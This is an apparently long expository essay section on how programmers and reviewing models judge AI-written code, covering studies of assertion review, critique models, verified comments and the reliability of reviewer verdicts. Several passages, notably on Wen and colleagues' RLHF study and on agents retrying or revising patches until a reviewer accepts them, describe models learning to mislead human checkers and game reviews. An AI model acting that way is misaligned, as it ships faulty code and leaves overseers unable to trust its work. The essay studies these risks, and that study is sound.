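Two of the paper's points have held up better than its predictions. One is that requirements start out informal, while a specification is formal, so at least one step between them can't be a formal proof. De Millo and colleagues thought this was obvious and were surprised that anyone disputed it. Testing a specification on right and wrong answers makes this step more reliable, but someone still has to decide which answers are right.

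A proof that a program agrees with its specification is valuable only if the two have independent origins. In 1979, the worry was that programmers would adjust each to fit the other during development. A model that writes both from a single reading of a request has the same problem from the start. If it wrongly takes "largest" to mean largest in absolute value, it can write that into both the postcondition and the code, and the verifier will correctly report that they agree. Only someone who knows what the user meant and can read the specification well enough to see the difference will notice the mistake.

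## How well people judge code, specifications and explanations

Anyone who relies on an accepted proof still has to read the specification and decide whether it describes the intended behavior. Without a proof, people have to judge the code itself, often alongside a model's explanation. Researchers have tested how accurately programmers judge specifications and code, and whether comments, reasons, critiques or verified facts help.

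### Recognising a wrong assertion

Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, showed 86 Python programmers, two thirds of them professional developers, short functions from HumanEval. Each function came with an assertion, written by a model, that expressed a postcondition. The participants had to assume that the function was right and decide whether the assertion described its results correctly. Here is one of the functions, slightly condensed:

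```
def common(l1, l2):
    """Return the sorted unique elements found in both lists."""
    shared = set()
    for a in l1:
        for b in l2:
            if a == b: shared.add(a)
    return sorted(shared)
```

In the assertions, `ret` stands for the function's result. The correct assertion requires every element of the result to be in both lists, and the result to be sorted and free of duplicates:

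```
assert all(v in l1 and v in l2 for v in ret) and ret == sorted(set(ret))
```

The wrong assertion looks just as reasonable:

```
assert ret == sorted([v for v in l1 if v in l2 and ret.count(v) == 1])
```

One incorrect assertion checks a function that returns the distinct elements common to two lists, `l1` and `l2`. The assertion collects the elements of `l1` that are also in `l2`. Its condition `ret.count(v) == 1` removes no duplicates, although it seems to, because it counts how often an element appears in the function's result, which never contains duplicates. If `l1` is [1, 1, 2] and `l2` is [1, 4], the function correctly returns [1], but the assertion expects [1, 1] and fails. Of the programmers who saw the correct assertion, 92% judged it correct, but only 10% of those who saw the incorrect one noticed the error.

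No other function had such a wide gap. Over all 26 functions, participants recognised 73.9% of the correct assertions and 49.0% of the wrong ones. Their review reduced the share of wrong assertions only from half of those they saw to about 41% of those they accepted. They rated their confidence at about 4 out of 5 regardless of whether the assertion was correct or whether they had judged it correctly. Neither programming experience nor practice in writing assertions predicted who would do well.

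Participants who caught a wrong assertion took 123 seconds on average, while those who accepted one took 97. Kaufman and Murali suggest that people may be inclined to accept what an AI system produces, or that refuting a logical statement may be harder than confirming it. In another experiment, *Where AI Use Is Normalized* (2026), reviewers rated four pieces of code with randomly assigned labels for the author's seniority and use of AI. The seniority label biased their ratings but the AI label did not, which gives some reason to doubt that an AI label alone makes people lenient.

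In the assertion experiment, an assertion counted as correct if it never rejected a right result, so a very weak assertion could qualify. The correct assertion for `common`, for example, doesn't require the result to contain all the shared elements, so a function that always returned an empty list would pass it. Participants therefore mainly had to spot assertions that were too strict, rather than weak ones, which are more dangerous because they let wrong programs through.

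Kaufman and Murali asked participants how completely each assertion covered the function's behaviour. Among correct assertions, those that could catch more faulty versions of the function tended to get higher ratings, but the correlation was weak (0.18).

The assertions came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now very old models. Newer models make fewer mistakes of this kind, so programmers will see fewer wrong assertions. That doesn't make programmers better at recognising them, and the remaining mistakes may be easier or harder to spot.

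### Comments that describe the assertion

Each participant saw some assertions alone and most of them with a comment that described the assertion in English. The researchers prepared four kinds of comment for every assertion. These are the four for the correct assertion about `common`, in shortened form:

| Kind of comment | Difference from the assertion | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | None | The elements are in both lists, and the result is sorted and has no duplicates |
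| Over-specified | Adds a requirement | As above, and each element appears exactly once in both lists |
| Under-specified | Leaves out a requirement | The elements are in both lists, and the result is sorted |
| Incorrect | Adds one and leaves out another | The result contains all the elements that the lists share |

Before collecting the data, Kaufman and Murali predicted that comments would make judgments more accurate. They found no such benefit, even from exact comments. This is surprising because an exact comment on a wrong assertion states the faulty requirement in plain English, which the reader can compare with the function's description.

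Under-specified comments may have made participants less accurate. Participants were right 54.3% of the time when they saw one and 62.7% of the time when they saw no comment, although the researchers treat that difference as anecdotal. The difference in accuracy between under-specified and exact comments was statistically significant (p = 0.037), but the researchers compared several kinds of comment without correcting for multiple comparisons, so it could still be due to chance. There is stronger evidence that under-specified comments raised confidence, from an average of 3.99 with no comment to 4.25 (p = 0.005). Over-specified and incorrect comments had no comparable effects.

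Leaving something out is also one of the most common faults in models' own explanations, as when Gemini overlooked a negative index. A reader may feel more certain without learning anything about the missing case. However, the comments in this experiment only restated what the assertion requires and did not argue that it was right. An argument might affect readers more than these comments did, either by persuading them that a wrong assertion is right or by giving them good reasons to accept a right one.

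Reading the comments also took time. Participants spent an average of 94 seconds on an assertion without a comment and between 105 and 115 seconds on one with a comment.

### How programmers reached their judgments

Kaufman and Murali then had ten other programmers think aloud while judging assertions for five of the functions, always with an exact comment. The researchers identified five strategies, which participants often combined:

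- comparing each part of the assertion with the function or its description
- following the logic of the assertion step by step
- trying an example that the assertion accepts
- looking for an example that makes the assertion fail
- relying on intuition

Comparing an assertion with the requirements works well when a requirement is plainly missing. For a function that should accept three numbers only if all are integers, a participant saw at once that the wrong assertion had nothing about integers. But the wrong assertion for `common` has a part that seems to match each requirement: one for membership in both lists, one for sorting and one for duplicates. A reader who only matches parts to requirements will find nothing missing. The error shows up only with an input that has a repeated element, such as [1, 1, 2].

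Participants seldom looked for a counterexample unless they already doubted the assertion. They used one in 18 of the 29 cases where they judged an assertion wrong, but in 14 of those 18, something else had made them suspicious first. Running a specification on right and wrong results does not depend on anyone having doubts.

Intuition was the least reliable strategy. The ten programmers relied on it at least partly in 12 of their 50 judgments and got seven of those wrong, compared with only four of the other 38. Overall, they were right in 39 of 50 cases, while participants in the main experiment were right only a little over half the time on the same five functions. Having to explain their reasoning aloud may have made the ten more careful, though the group is too small to be sure.

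### Programs that pass the tests people write

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model using scores based on people's ratings of model outputs. If people approve of some wrong programs, the training also rewards whatever made those programs look right.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tried to measure this effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They first watched people judge programs written for contest problems, and found that people wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. They had too few human ratings to train on, so they used an automatic substitute. A program was rewarded for passing the two simplest of the problem's tests (34 on average), meaning the two that most of the untrained model's programs could pass. The substitute agreed with people's verdicts (a correlation of 0.59) nearly as well as people agreed with one another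 (0.63).

The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on this reward. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering then judged programs it wrote before and after the training, without knowing which were which. They had ten minutes for each program and could write and run their own tests.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Judgments that were wrong | 31.3% | 45.7% |
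| Wrong programs that students accepted | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The second row covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after. The share of programs that students approved rose by 14.3 percentage points, but the share that were correct barely changed. The students spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they did not put in less effort. Nine of the ten students made more errors after the training, although with so few people the increase is only just statistically significant (p = 0.049).

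The students saw programs without any explanation, so the code itself misled them. Before the training, a wrong program usually failed the first test a student wrote. Afterwards, some wrong programs passed all the student's tests, typically three to five. One of these passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, while the earlier program for the same problem had passed 58.3% and was easier to catch. The later programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow, so students stopped trying to follow the logic and relied on their tests. These programs also contained fewer of the obvious mistakes that students looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

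In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts, 2026), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code behind the experiment and found serious flaws. In the programming task, the training software truncated 30% to 35% of the problem descriptions, so the model may have lacked information it needed. It also limited each solution to 384 tokens, which favours short, dense programs and could by itself have made the code harder to read.

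The flaws were worse in the other half of the study, where the model answered questions about long stories and argued for its answers. The software shortened the stories so much that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained the information needed to answer, and the program that scored the arguments was not given the story. Under these conditions, the model could learn to argue convincingly but had little chance of learning to answer correctly. Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with full stories and a newer model, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72%.

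They repeated only one of the two versions of the question-answering experiment, and didn't rerun the programming task or ask people to judge any outputs. They accept that training on human approval gives a model an incentive to mislead, and doubt only that this study shows how large the effect is in ordinary training.

Part of the programming result still holds, because the students did misjudge the later programs more often, whatever made those programs misleading. Wen and colleagues also trained a version of the model with a reward for passing all the tests. It solved more problems and misled people far less. The limits on length presumably applied to that version too, so they are unlikely to explain the whole difference between the two versions.

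The figures are weak evidence about anything outside this experiment, which involved one small model and ten students. The reward came from tests, so the experiment isn't direct evidence about training on people's ratings. A safer, narrower conclusion is that if training selects programs that pass a few simple tests, a person learns little by checking them with a few simple tests. The same problem arises when a programmer checks a coding agent's patch on examples the agent has already tried.

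### Reasons, trust and agreement

Giving reasons for a recommendation changed what people decided in an experiment on code review. In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review*, Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues (2026) asked 34 people, about half of them working developers, to accept or reject nine small changes to Python programs. GPT-4o recommended a decision on each change. Participants saw three changes with only the recommendation, three with the recommendation and a list of reasons averaging 320 words, and three with both of these plus notes attached to the relevant lines.

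| What participants saw | Stated trust, out of 5 | Agreement with the recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 3.41 | 67% |
| Recommendation and reasons | 3.77 | 89% |
| Recommendation, reasons and notes on lines | 3.99 | 77% |

Adding reasons raised agreement by 22 percentage points, while adding notes raised stated trust further but not agreement. After correction for multiple comparisons, only two differences remain significant: agreement was higher with reasons than without, and trust was higher with the full explanation than with none. The drop in agreement from 89% to 77% when notes were added may therefore be chance. Gao and colleagues suggest that the extra detail gave people more to dispute, and all the written comments doubting the model's reasoning came from the version with notes.

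Every recommendation matched the project's actual decision, so participants who agreed with the model were also right by that standard. The reasons therefore seem to have helped, but the experiment can't show whether participants weighed them or were just reassured by having some. If they were just reassured, bad reasons for a wrong recommendation might have raised agreement just as much. Gao and colleagues propose a follow-up with flawed recommendations to test this.

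One participant's comment shows why more scrutiny does not always lead to a better decision. The participant thought the model's argument contradicted its recommendation to reject a change, and so accepted the change, which the project had rejected.

A programming mistake also spoiled the random assignment. Some changes appeared more often with one kind of explanation than with another, so part of the difference may come from the changes themselves.

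### Critiques as an aid to reviewers

A model can list the faults it finds in a piece of code instead of justifying a verdict, so that each item gives the human reviewer something specific to check. In an early trial of this idea, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, to write critiques (*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024).

Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and checked that an existing critic model missed each bug at least some of the time. They then rated several critiques of the altered code, and the researchers trained CriticGPT on the ratings. In one example, a function is supposed to open only files inside the directory `/safedir`. The code checks that the path begins with `/safedir`, but the path of a file in `/safedir2` also begins that way. CriticGPT flagged the risk that someone could get around the check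 with a similarly named directory.

CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than contractors did, even though the contractors had a median of five years' experience in Python and spent about 50 minutes on each review. When contractors started from CriticGPT's critique, their reviews covered the serious problems better than unaided reviews did, but no better than the critique alone. They improved the critiques mainly by deleting bad comments. The assisted reviews contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's critiques, but more than unaided reviews.

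Critiques with more claims were more likely to include both the real bug and bugs that didn't exist. A longer list of faults is therefore not necessarily better for the reviewer, who has to check every item.

McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on answers, mostly unrelated to code, that a contractor had rated flawless. When the critic reported a problem, people reviewed the answer again with the critique, and in 24% of these cases they found a fault that substantially lowered the rating. When a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without a critique, they found such a fault in only 6%. The comparison favours the critic because the 24% covers only answers in which it had reported a problem.

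A controlled trial of ordinary code review gave less encouraging results. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) planted 48 problems in 12 programs and asked 29 developers to review them. Some reviews started from scratch, some from a review by GPT-4, and some from a perfect list of the planted problems, presented as a model's work.

Developers found a median of 50% of the planted problems, with or without a review from GPT-4. GPT-4's reviews already contained 42% of the planted problems on average, so the developers who used them added little. These developers kept 89% of the points GPT-4 raised and concentrated on the lines it mentioned, while developers who started without a review covered a wider range of lines. GPT-4's reviews led developers to report more problems, but the additional ones were mostly minor.

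One of the serious problems GPT-4 missed was in a function that converts numbers to other bases. The program used base 8 for hexadecimal, which is base 16.

Even the perfect list did not save time, because developers still had to understand each point and check it against the code. Tufano and colleagues recommend, but did not test, showing the model's review only after the developer has finished, so that it can't narrow the developer's search. Most of the planted problems were weaknesses such as duplicated code or misleading documentation, so the results apply only partly to finding bugs.

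In both trials, people who were given a critique added few findings of their own, so the combined review was about as thorough as the better reviewer, human or model, working alone. This may explain why the trials' results differed. CriticGPT was better than the contractors at finding bugs and so improved their reviews, while GPT-4 with a one-line prompt was no better than the developers. If so, critiques from today's much stronger models should help more, but people would contribute mainly by removing false alarms.

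People can notice things in code that models miss. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) compared ChatGPT's reviews with those of human reviewers on 179 real code changes. ChatGPT made only 10% of the suggestions that the human reviewers made, and about 40% of its additional suggestions were meaningful. A developer who reads the model's list first and then stops looking may miss much of what they would have found, which is a reason to have people review the code first.

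Evidence from workplaces is mixed. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) describes an industrial study of 4,335 proposed code changes. Developers acted on many of the automated comments but also reported faulty and irrelevant ones, and the changes took longer on average to close. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a survey of 2,590 people at a large software company, those who used AI for reviews found it no easier to keep up with the volume of changes. This correlation may arise because the teams with the most to review are also the most likely to use AI.

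Researchers still consider much of this an open question. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) calls for controlled studies of whether reviewers defer too much to AI and which kinds of evidence about AI-written code improve their reviews.

In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. McAleese and colleagues suggest this could work better than a single critique, because the person hears a reply to each claim. They cite evidence from questions about short stories the judges had not read. The judges were more accurate when the debating models were more persuasive. A 2022 study that Wen and colleagues cite has the opposite result in its title, *Two-turn debate doesn't help humans answer hard reading comprehension questions*.

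Judges of code have an advantage over judges of such stories because they can run the program. If one model claims that a function is wrong, the judge can ask for an input on which it fails. If neither model produces one, the judge would still have to weigh arguments, because the model defending the function has no equally short way to prove it correct.

### Verified facts as comments

Comments are more useful if the reader knows they are true. *VIVERRA* (Wu, Klopfenstein and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which GPT-5.1 writes a C program together with assertions about it. Bounded model checkers then try to prove each assertion for every run in which no loop makes more than five passes. The system adds the proved assertions to the program as English comments. For 17 programs, it proved an average of about 28 out of 30 assertions without further assumptions.

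To test whether the comments help, the researchers wrote ten multiple-choice questions about the programs, each based on one proved assertion. Online workers with a background in information technology had three minutes to answer a single question, and at least 20 people answered each question with the comments and another 20 without. The comments raised accuracy on eight questions and made no difference on the other two. On a question about the order in which a program prints the points of a network, accuracy rose from 40% to 100%, but people took 96 seconds to answer instead of 82.

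Each question was about a fact stated in one of the comments, so the comments partly gave away the answers. Finding a bug is different because the reader doesn't know in advance which fact matters. The experiment also had no group with unverified comments. True comments would probably have helped just as much without a proof. The proof helps by excluding false comments, which would have misled people. Nothing in the results suggests that readers understood or valued the proof.

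The proofs also cover only a reduced version of each program, which a reader might not realize. Before checking a program, a model rewrites it so that its loops run at most five times, for instance by reducing the maximum size of a list. The comments then appear in the original program, where a list may have 100 elements and a fact proved for the reduced version may not hold.

A sorting program in the paper has another kind of gap. One intended property was that a counter should equal the number of swaps the program makes. The model turned this into an assertion placed immediately after an assignment:

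```
*total_swaps = local_total_swaps;
assert(*total_swaps == local_total_swaps);
```

The assertion is true because the line above it makes the two values equal, so it would be true even if the program never counted a swap. A reader who saw the original English property marked as verified would believe something the tools had not proved.

Wu and colleagues warn that partial specifications can mislead people into thinking a whole program is correct. They recommend interfaces that show clearly what each guarantee covers, along with continued testing and human review.

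## How far to rely on a verdict one cannot check

Many people who get code from a model have no proof that it is correct, no good tests and little time to read it. They must decide whether to use it based on a reviewing model's verdict. The reliability of an acceptance depends on the reviewer's error rates and on what share of the submitted patches were correct.

### From error rates to the share of bad patches

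Ugare and Chandra's agent recognised 93.0% of the equivalent pairs in their set of difficult patch pairs and wrongly called 17.1% of the others equivalent. Comparing two patches isn't the same as reviewing one, so these rates serve here only as an illustration. Suppose a reviewer accepts 93.0% of good patches and 17.1% of bad ones. If 800 of 1,000 submitted patches are good, it accepts 744 of those and about 34 of the 200 bad ones, so about 4% of the 778 accepted patches are bad.

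This is Bayes' rule. If g is the share of submissions that are good, the share of bad patches among those accepted is

0.171 × (1 - g) / (0.171 × (1 - g) + 0.930 × g)

| Good patches per 1,000 | Good ones accepted | Bad ones accepted | Bad share of accepted | Good share of rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 744 | 34 | 4% | 25% |
| 500 | 465 | 86 | 16% | 8% |
| 200 | 186 | 137 | 42% | 2% |

The reviewer is equally accurate in every row. Its acceptance multiplies the odds that a patch is good by 0.930/0.171, or about 5.4. Odds of 4 to 1 become about 22 to 1, while odds of 1 to 4 become about 1.4 to 1. To tell how far to trust an acceptance, users therefore need to know both the reviewer's accuracy and roughly how often the coding model succeeds at this kind of task.

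The 17.1% comes from just 12 errors in 70 pairs, so the true rate could plausibly be from 10% to 28%. The share of bad patches in the middle row would then be between 10% and 23%.

### Searching for a patch that the reviewer accepts

The table assumes one review per patch, with nobody selecting patches for their chance of passing. Coding agents often keep trying until something passes. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives an exact formula for this. Let a be the probability that an attempt is both good and accepted, and s the probability that it is accepted at all. If an agent makes N attempts at a task and submits a random one of those accepted, the submission is good with probability

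(a/s) × (1 - (1 - s)^N)

As N grows, the second factor approaches 1 and the result approaches a/s, the share of good patches among accepted ones. More attempts raise the chance that the agent has something to submit, but not the chance that an accepted patch is good.

On a single task, then, searching does not change the share of accepted patches that are bad. Over a mix of tasks it raises that share, because most of the extra accepted patches come from hard tasks. Suppose half the tasks are easy, with 95% of attempts good, and half are hard, with 5% good. With one attempt per task, half the submissions are good and 16% of the accepted patches are bad, as in the table. The reviewer rejects about four in five attempts at the hard tasks, but if the agent retries until one is accepted, every task ends with an accepted patch. That patch is bad on about 1% of the easy tasks and 78% of the hard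 ones, or 39% of all tasks.

This example assumes that the reviewer's error rates are the same on easy and hard tasks. Iyengar found that one model reviewing patches was more lenient on easy issues, which would weaken the effect. Measurements are still consistent with it. In *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), experts rechecked mathematics answers that a verifier had accepted, and the share that were wrong rose with the number of attempts the model had needed. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) reports a steep rise for Llama 3.1 70B on programming tasks and a much gentler one for Code Llama.

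An agent can also resubmit the same bad patch. If the reviewer's verdicts were independent, five reviews would produce at least one acceptance 61% of the time. Real verdicts tend to repeat, which makes resubmission less effective but also extra reviewers less useful. In Iyengar's data, a third of the wrong answers to one set of mathematics problems passed at least six of eight judging models. Taking the majority of nine verdicts on those problems raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 51% to 53%. On a set of science questions, the same method cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter.

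An agent that can read the reviewer's objections may pass review even more often, by revising a patch until the objections stop, whether or not the fault is gone. Training on the reviewer's verdicts has a similar effect over many thousands of patches. The 17.1% figure would then no longer apply, because it was measured on patches that nobody had optimised to pass review.

A better coding model can also change the reviewer's error rate. Iyengar found that HumanEval's original tests passed 1.5% of the programs by the small model Vicuna-7B that a larger set of tests showed to be wrong, and 31% of such programs by GPT-4o, presumably because a stronger model's mistakes are subtler. But stronger models also make fewer mistakes. If the share of good patches rose from 50% to 90% while false acceptances rose from 17.1% to 31%, bad patches would still fall from 16% to about 4% of those accepted.

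### When an unproved verdict is enough

Ugare and Chandra argue for using verdicts from an agent that only reads code. Such an agent doesn't need a working environment for every repository, as running tests does, or a formal description of every language and framework involved, as formal verification does. They propose using its verdicts as rewards when training coding models, and consider 93% accuracy close to what this requires. That may be optimistic. Random errors partly average out in training, but if the agent is consistently lenient about some kind of fault, the model can learn to produce it.

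The case is stronger for everyday use. Much code has no specification, and writing one can take longer than writing the program. Many mistakes are also easy to undo. In the top row of the table, accepting a patch is worthwhile on average as long as the harm from a bad one is less than about 22 times the benefit of a good one. In the bottom row, the limit is about 1.4 times. As coding models improve, users move toward the top row even if the reviewer stays the same.

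Sometimes a review isn't worth having even if it takes little effort. Iyengar studied an agent that attempted each of a set of real software issues once. Discarding every patch that a reviewing model rated below 50% lowered the share of issues resolved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the reviewer threw out correct patches and there was nothing to replace them. However, this measure treats a wrong patch as no worse than no patch, which people who demand stronger evidence dispute.

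Lahiri (2026) argues in *Intent Formalization* that model-written code is "plausible by construction but not correct by construction", and that people increasingly accept it with little or no review. A single gap in a parser, a login module or a payment system can do enormous damage. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* includes such damage in its calculations and finds that if a wrong solution is harmful enough, the best number of attempts is zero.

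The number of decisions matters too. If 4% of accepted patches are bad and the errors are independent, a team that accepts 16 patches has about an even chance of having accepted at least one bad patch. After 100 patches, it almost certainly has. If the errors share a cause, they may be rarer but affect many places at once.

Both sides could accept the same error rates and still disagree about how serious an error is. Calling an error "cheap to undo" also assumes that someone notices it. A user will notice a page that crashes, but a forum could run for years before anyone discovered that typing LOCKED gets around its permission check. I expect proofs to be most worthwhile where failures are serious and hard to see, and a precise description already exists. Network parsers fit these conditions well. Lahiri describes a system called 3DGen, in which models turn the prose of internet standards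 into formal descriptions of 20 data formats, and a verified tool then generates the parsers.

### What each kind of evidence asks of the user

| Evidence | What the user has to do | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prose explanation | Follow every step and think of the missing cases | A false or missing step goes unnoticed |
| Counterexample | Run one input, and know that it is allowed and what the result should be | Finding none proves little |
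| Test suite | Judge the expected results and whether the inputs cover enough | The bug lies outside the tests |
| Specification with a proof | Read the specification and compare it with what was wanted | The specification is too weak or means something else |
| The checker itself | Trust software that few people can inspect | A bug in the trusted base |

A counterexample requires the least work from the user, but it can only show that a program is wrong. To support a verdict that the program is correct, a proof lets the user read the specification instead of the code, which is usually shorter but not always easier. Lahiri gives the example of a two-line Dafny specification for finding the elements that two lists share. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but an empty output list always satisfies it, as with the assertion for `common`. An automatic check exposed this gap by changing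 correct outputs and testing whether the specification rejected them.

Non-programmers can do few of the things in the table. *From Prompting to Verification* (2026) surveyed 162 people who program mainly by describing what they want to a model. Non-developers, novices and professionals were about equally aware that the model's code may be wrong, but their ability to do something about it depended on experience.

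### Letting users confirm what they meant

Lahiri calls translating a user's wishes into checkable statements "intent formalization". His example is a request to remove duplicates from a list. Given [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], the user might want [1, 2, 3, 4], with one copy of each number, or [1, 3, 4], with the repeated number gone. Only the user can settle this, so the aim is to learn as much as possible from each question the user is asked. The questions can be about single tests or general rules, depending on how much reliability the user needs.

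TiCoder, an early system of this kind, has a model write several candidate programs and tests. It then asks the user about the test that splits the candidates most evenly and discards the programs that conflict with the answer. If some candidates for `largest` compared absolute values, TiCoder could ask whether `largest([-5, 3])` should return 3. If every candidate made this mistake, no test would separate them on this point, and TiCoder might never ask about it.

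Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, tested TiCoder with 15 programmers, who had to find the one correct program among five suggestions or recognise that no correct one was left. They succeeded 40% of the time without help and 84% of the time when they first marked two tests as right or wrong. When they had to supply the expected output themselves, they succeeded 64% of the time, which was not significantly better than without help.

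One test asked for the smallest number missing from [1, 2, 4, 6], counting from 0. Everyone who saw the proposed answer 0 approved it, but half of those who had to give the answer themselves wrote 3. A mistake like this makes TiCoder discard every correct program. On another task, all the participants rejected two tests with wrong answers. That is encouraging compared with the experiment by Kaufman and colleagues, in which programmers caught 49% of wrong assertions. A concrete example may well be easier to judge than a general rule. But the participants who rejected the two tests were industry professionals and academics, and the researchers had chosen tests known to eliminate some of the wrong programs.

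Two proposals from 2026 are for people who can't read code. In *Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming*, Yuan, Lu and colleagues (2026) translate a program into structured English, mostly by fixed rules, so the text describes what the code actually does. A model compares this text with the request and flags suspicious lines for the user to resolve. Automatic tools then check the code against the confirmed text.

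The researchers first studied about 200 bugs from each of two models and found that more than 80% were visible in such a description. Nearly half of the visible bugs arose because the request had left something open. In the main evaluation, the method raised the share of correct programs from 29–73% to 65–94%, depending on the model and benchmark. However, a language model with access to the reference solution played the user, and few real users know what they want that precisely.

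Eight people also tried the method, four of them with little programming experience. They rated it above three alternatives for finding problems and for understanding the code, but it slowed them down on short tasks. The number of questions could be a bigger obstacle. With GPT-5.4, the system asked about nine questions per program on general tasks and 86 on complex finance tasks, and more than a third of the questions led to no change in the code.

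*FlowCheck* (Vir, Chilton and colleagues, 2026) lets users state what they expect of a web app by clicking on it. In one example, a shop displays "Discount applied!" when the customer enters a code, but the total never changes. The user clicks on the code field and then the total to specify that the first should update the second, and a program analyser checks every path through the relevant code. FlowCheck caught all 30 faults that the researchers had planted in four apps, while the best of three models caught 26. The comparison favours FlowCheck because the planted faults broke rules the researchers had already written down, and the models had to look for bugs without those rules.

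FlowCheck checks where a value comes from but not how the app calculates it, so it would miss a discount of 30% instead of 20%. It can fully check 11 of the 23 failures that the researchers had seen in model-written apps. They have not yet tested it with users.

*Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* describes a way to check specifications without involving the user. A model writes the specification separately in two formal languages, and the system accepts it only if a solver proves the two versions equivalent. This should catch many translation errors. But if the model interprets "remove duplicates" the same way both times, the two versions will pass the check even if the user meant something else.
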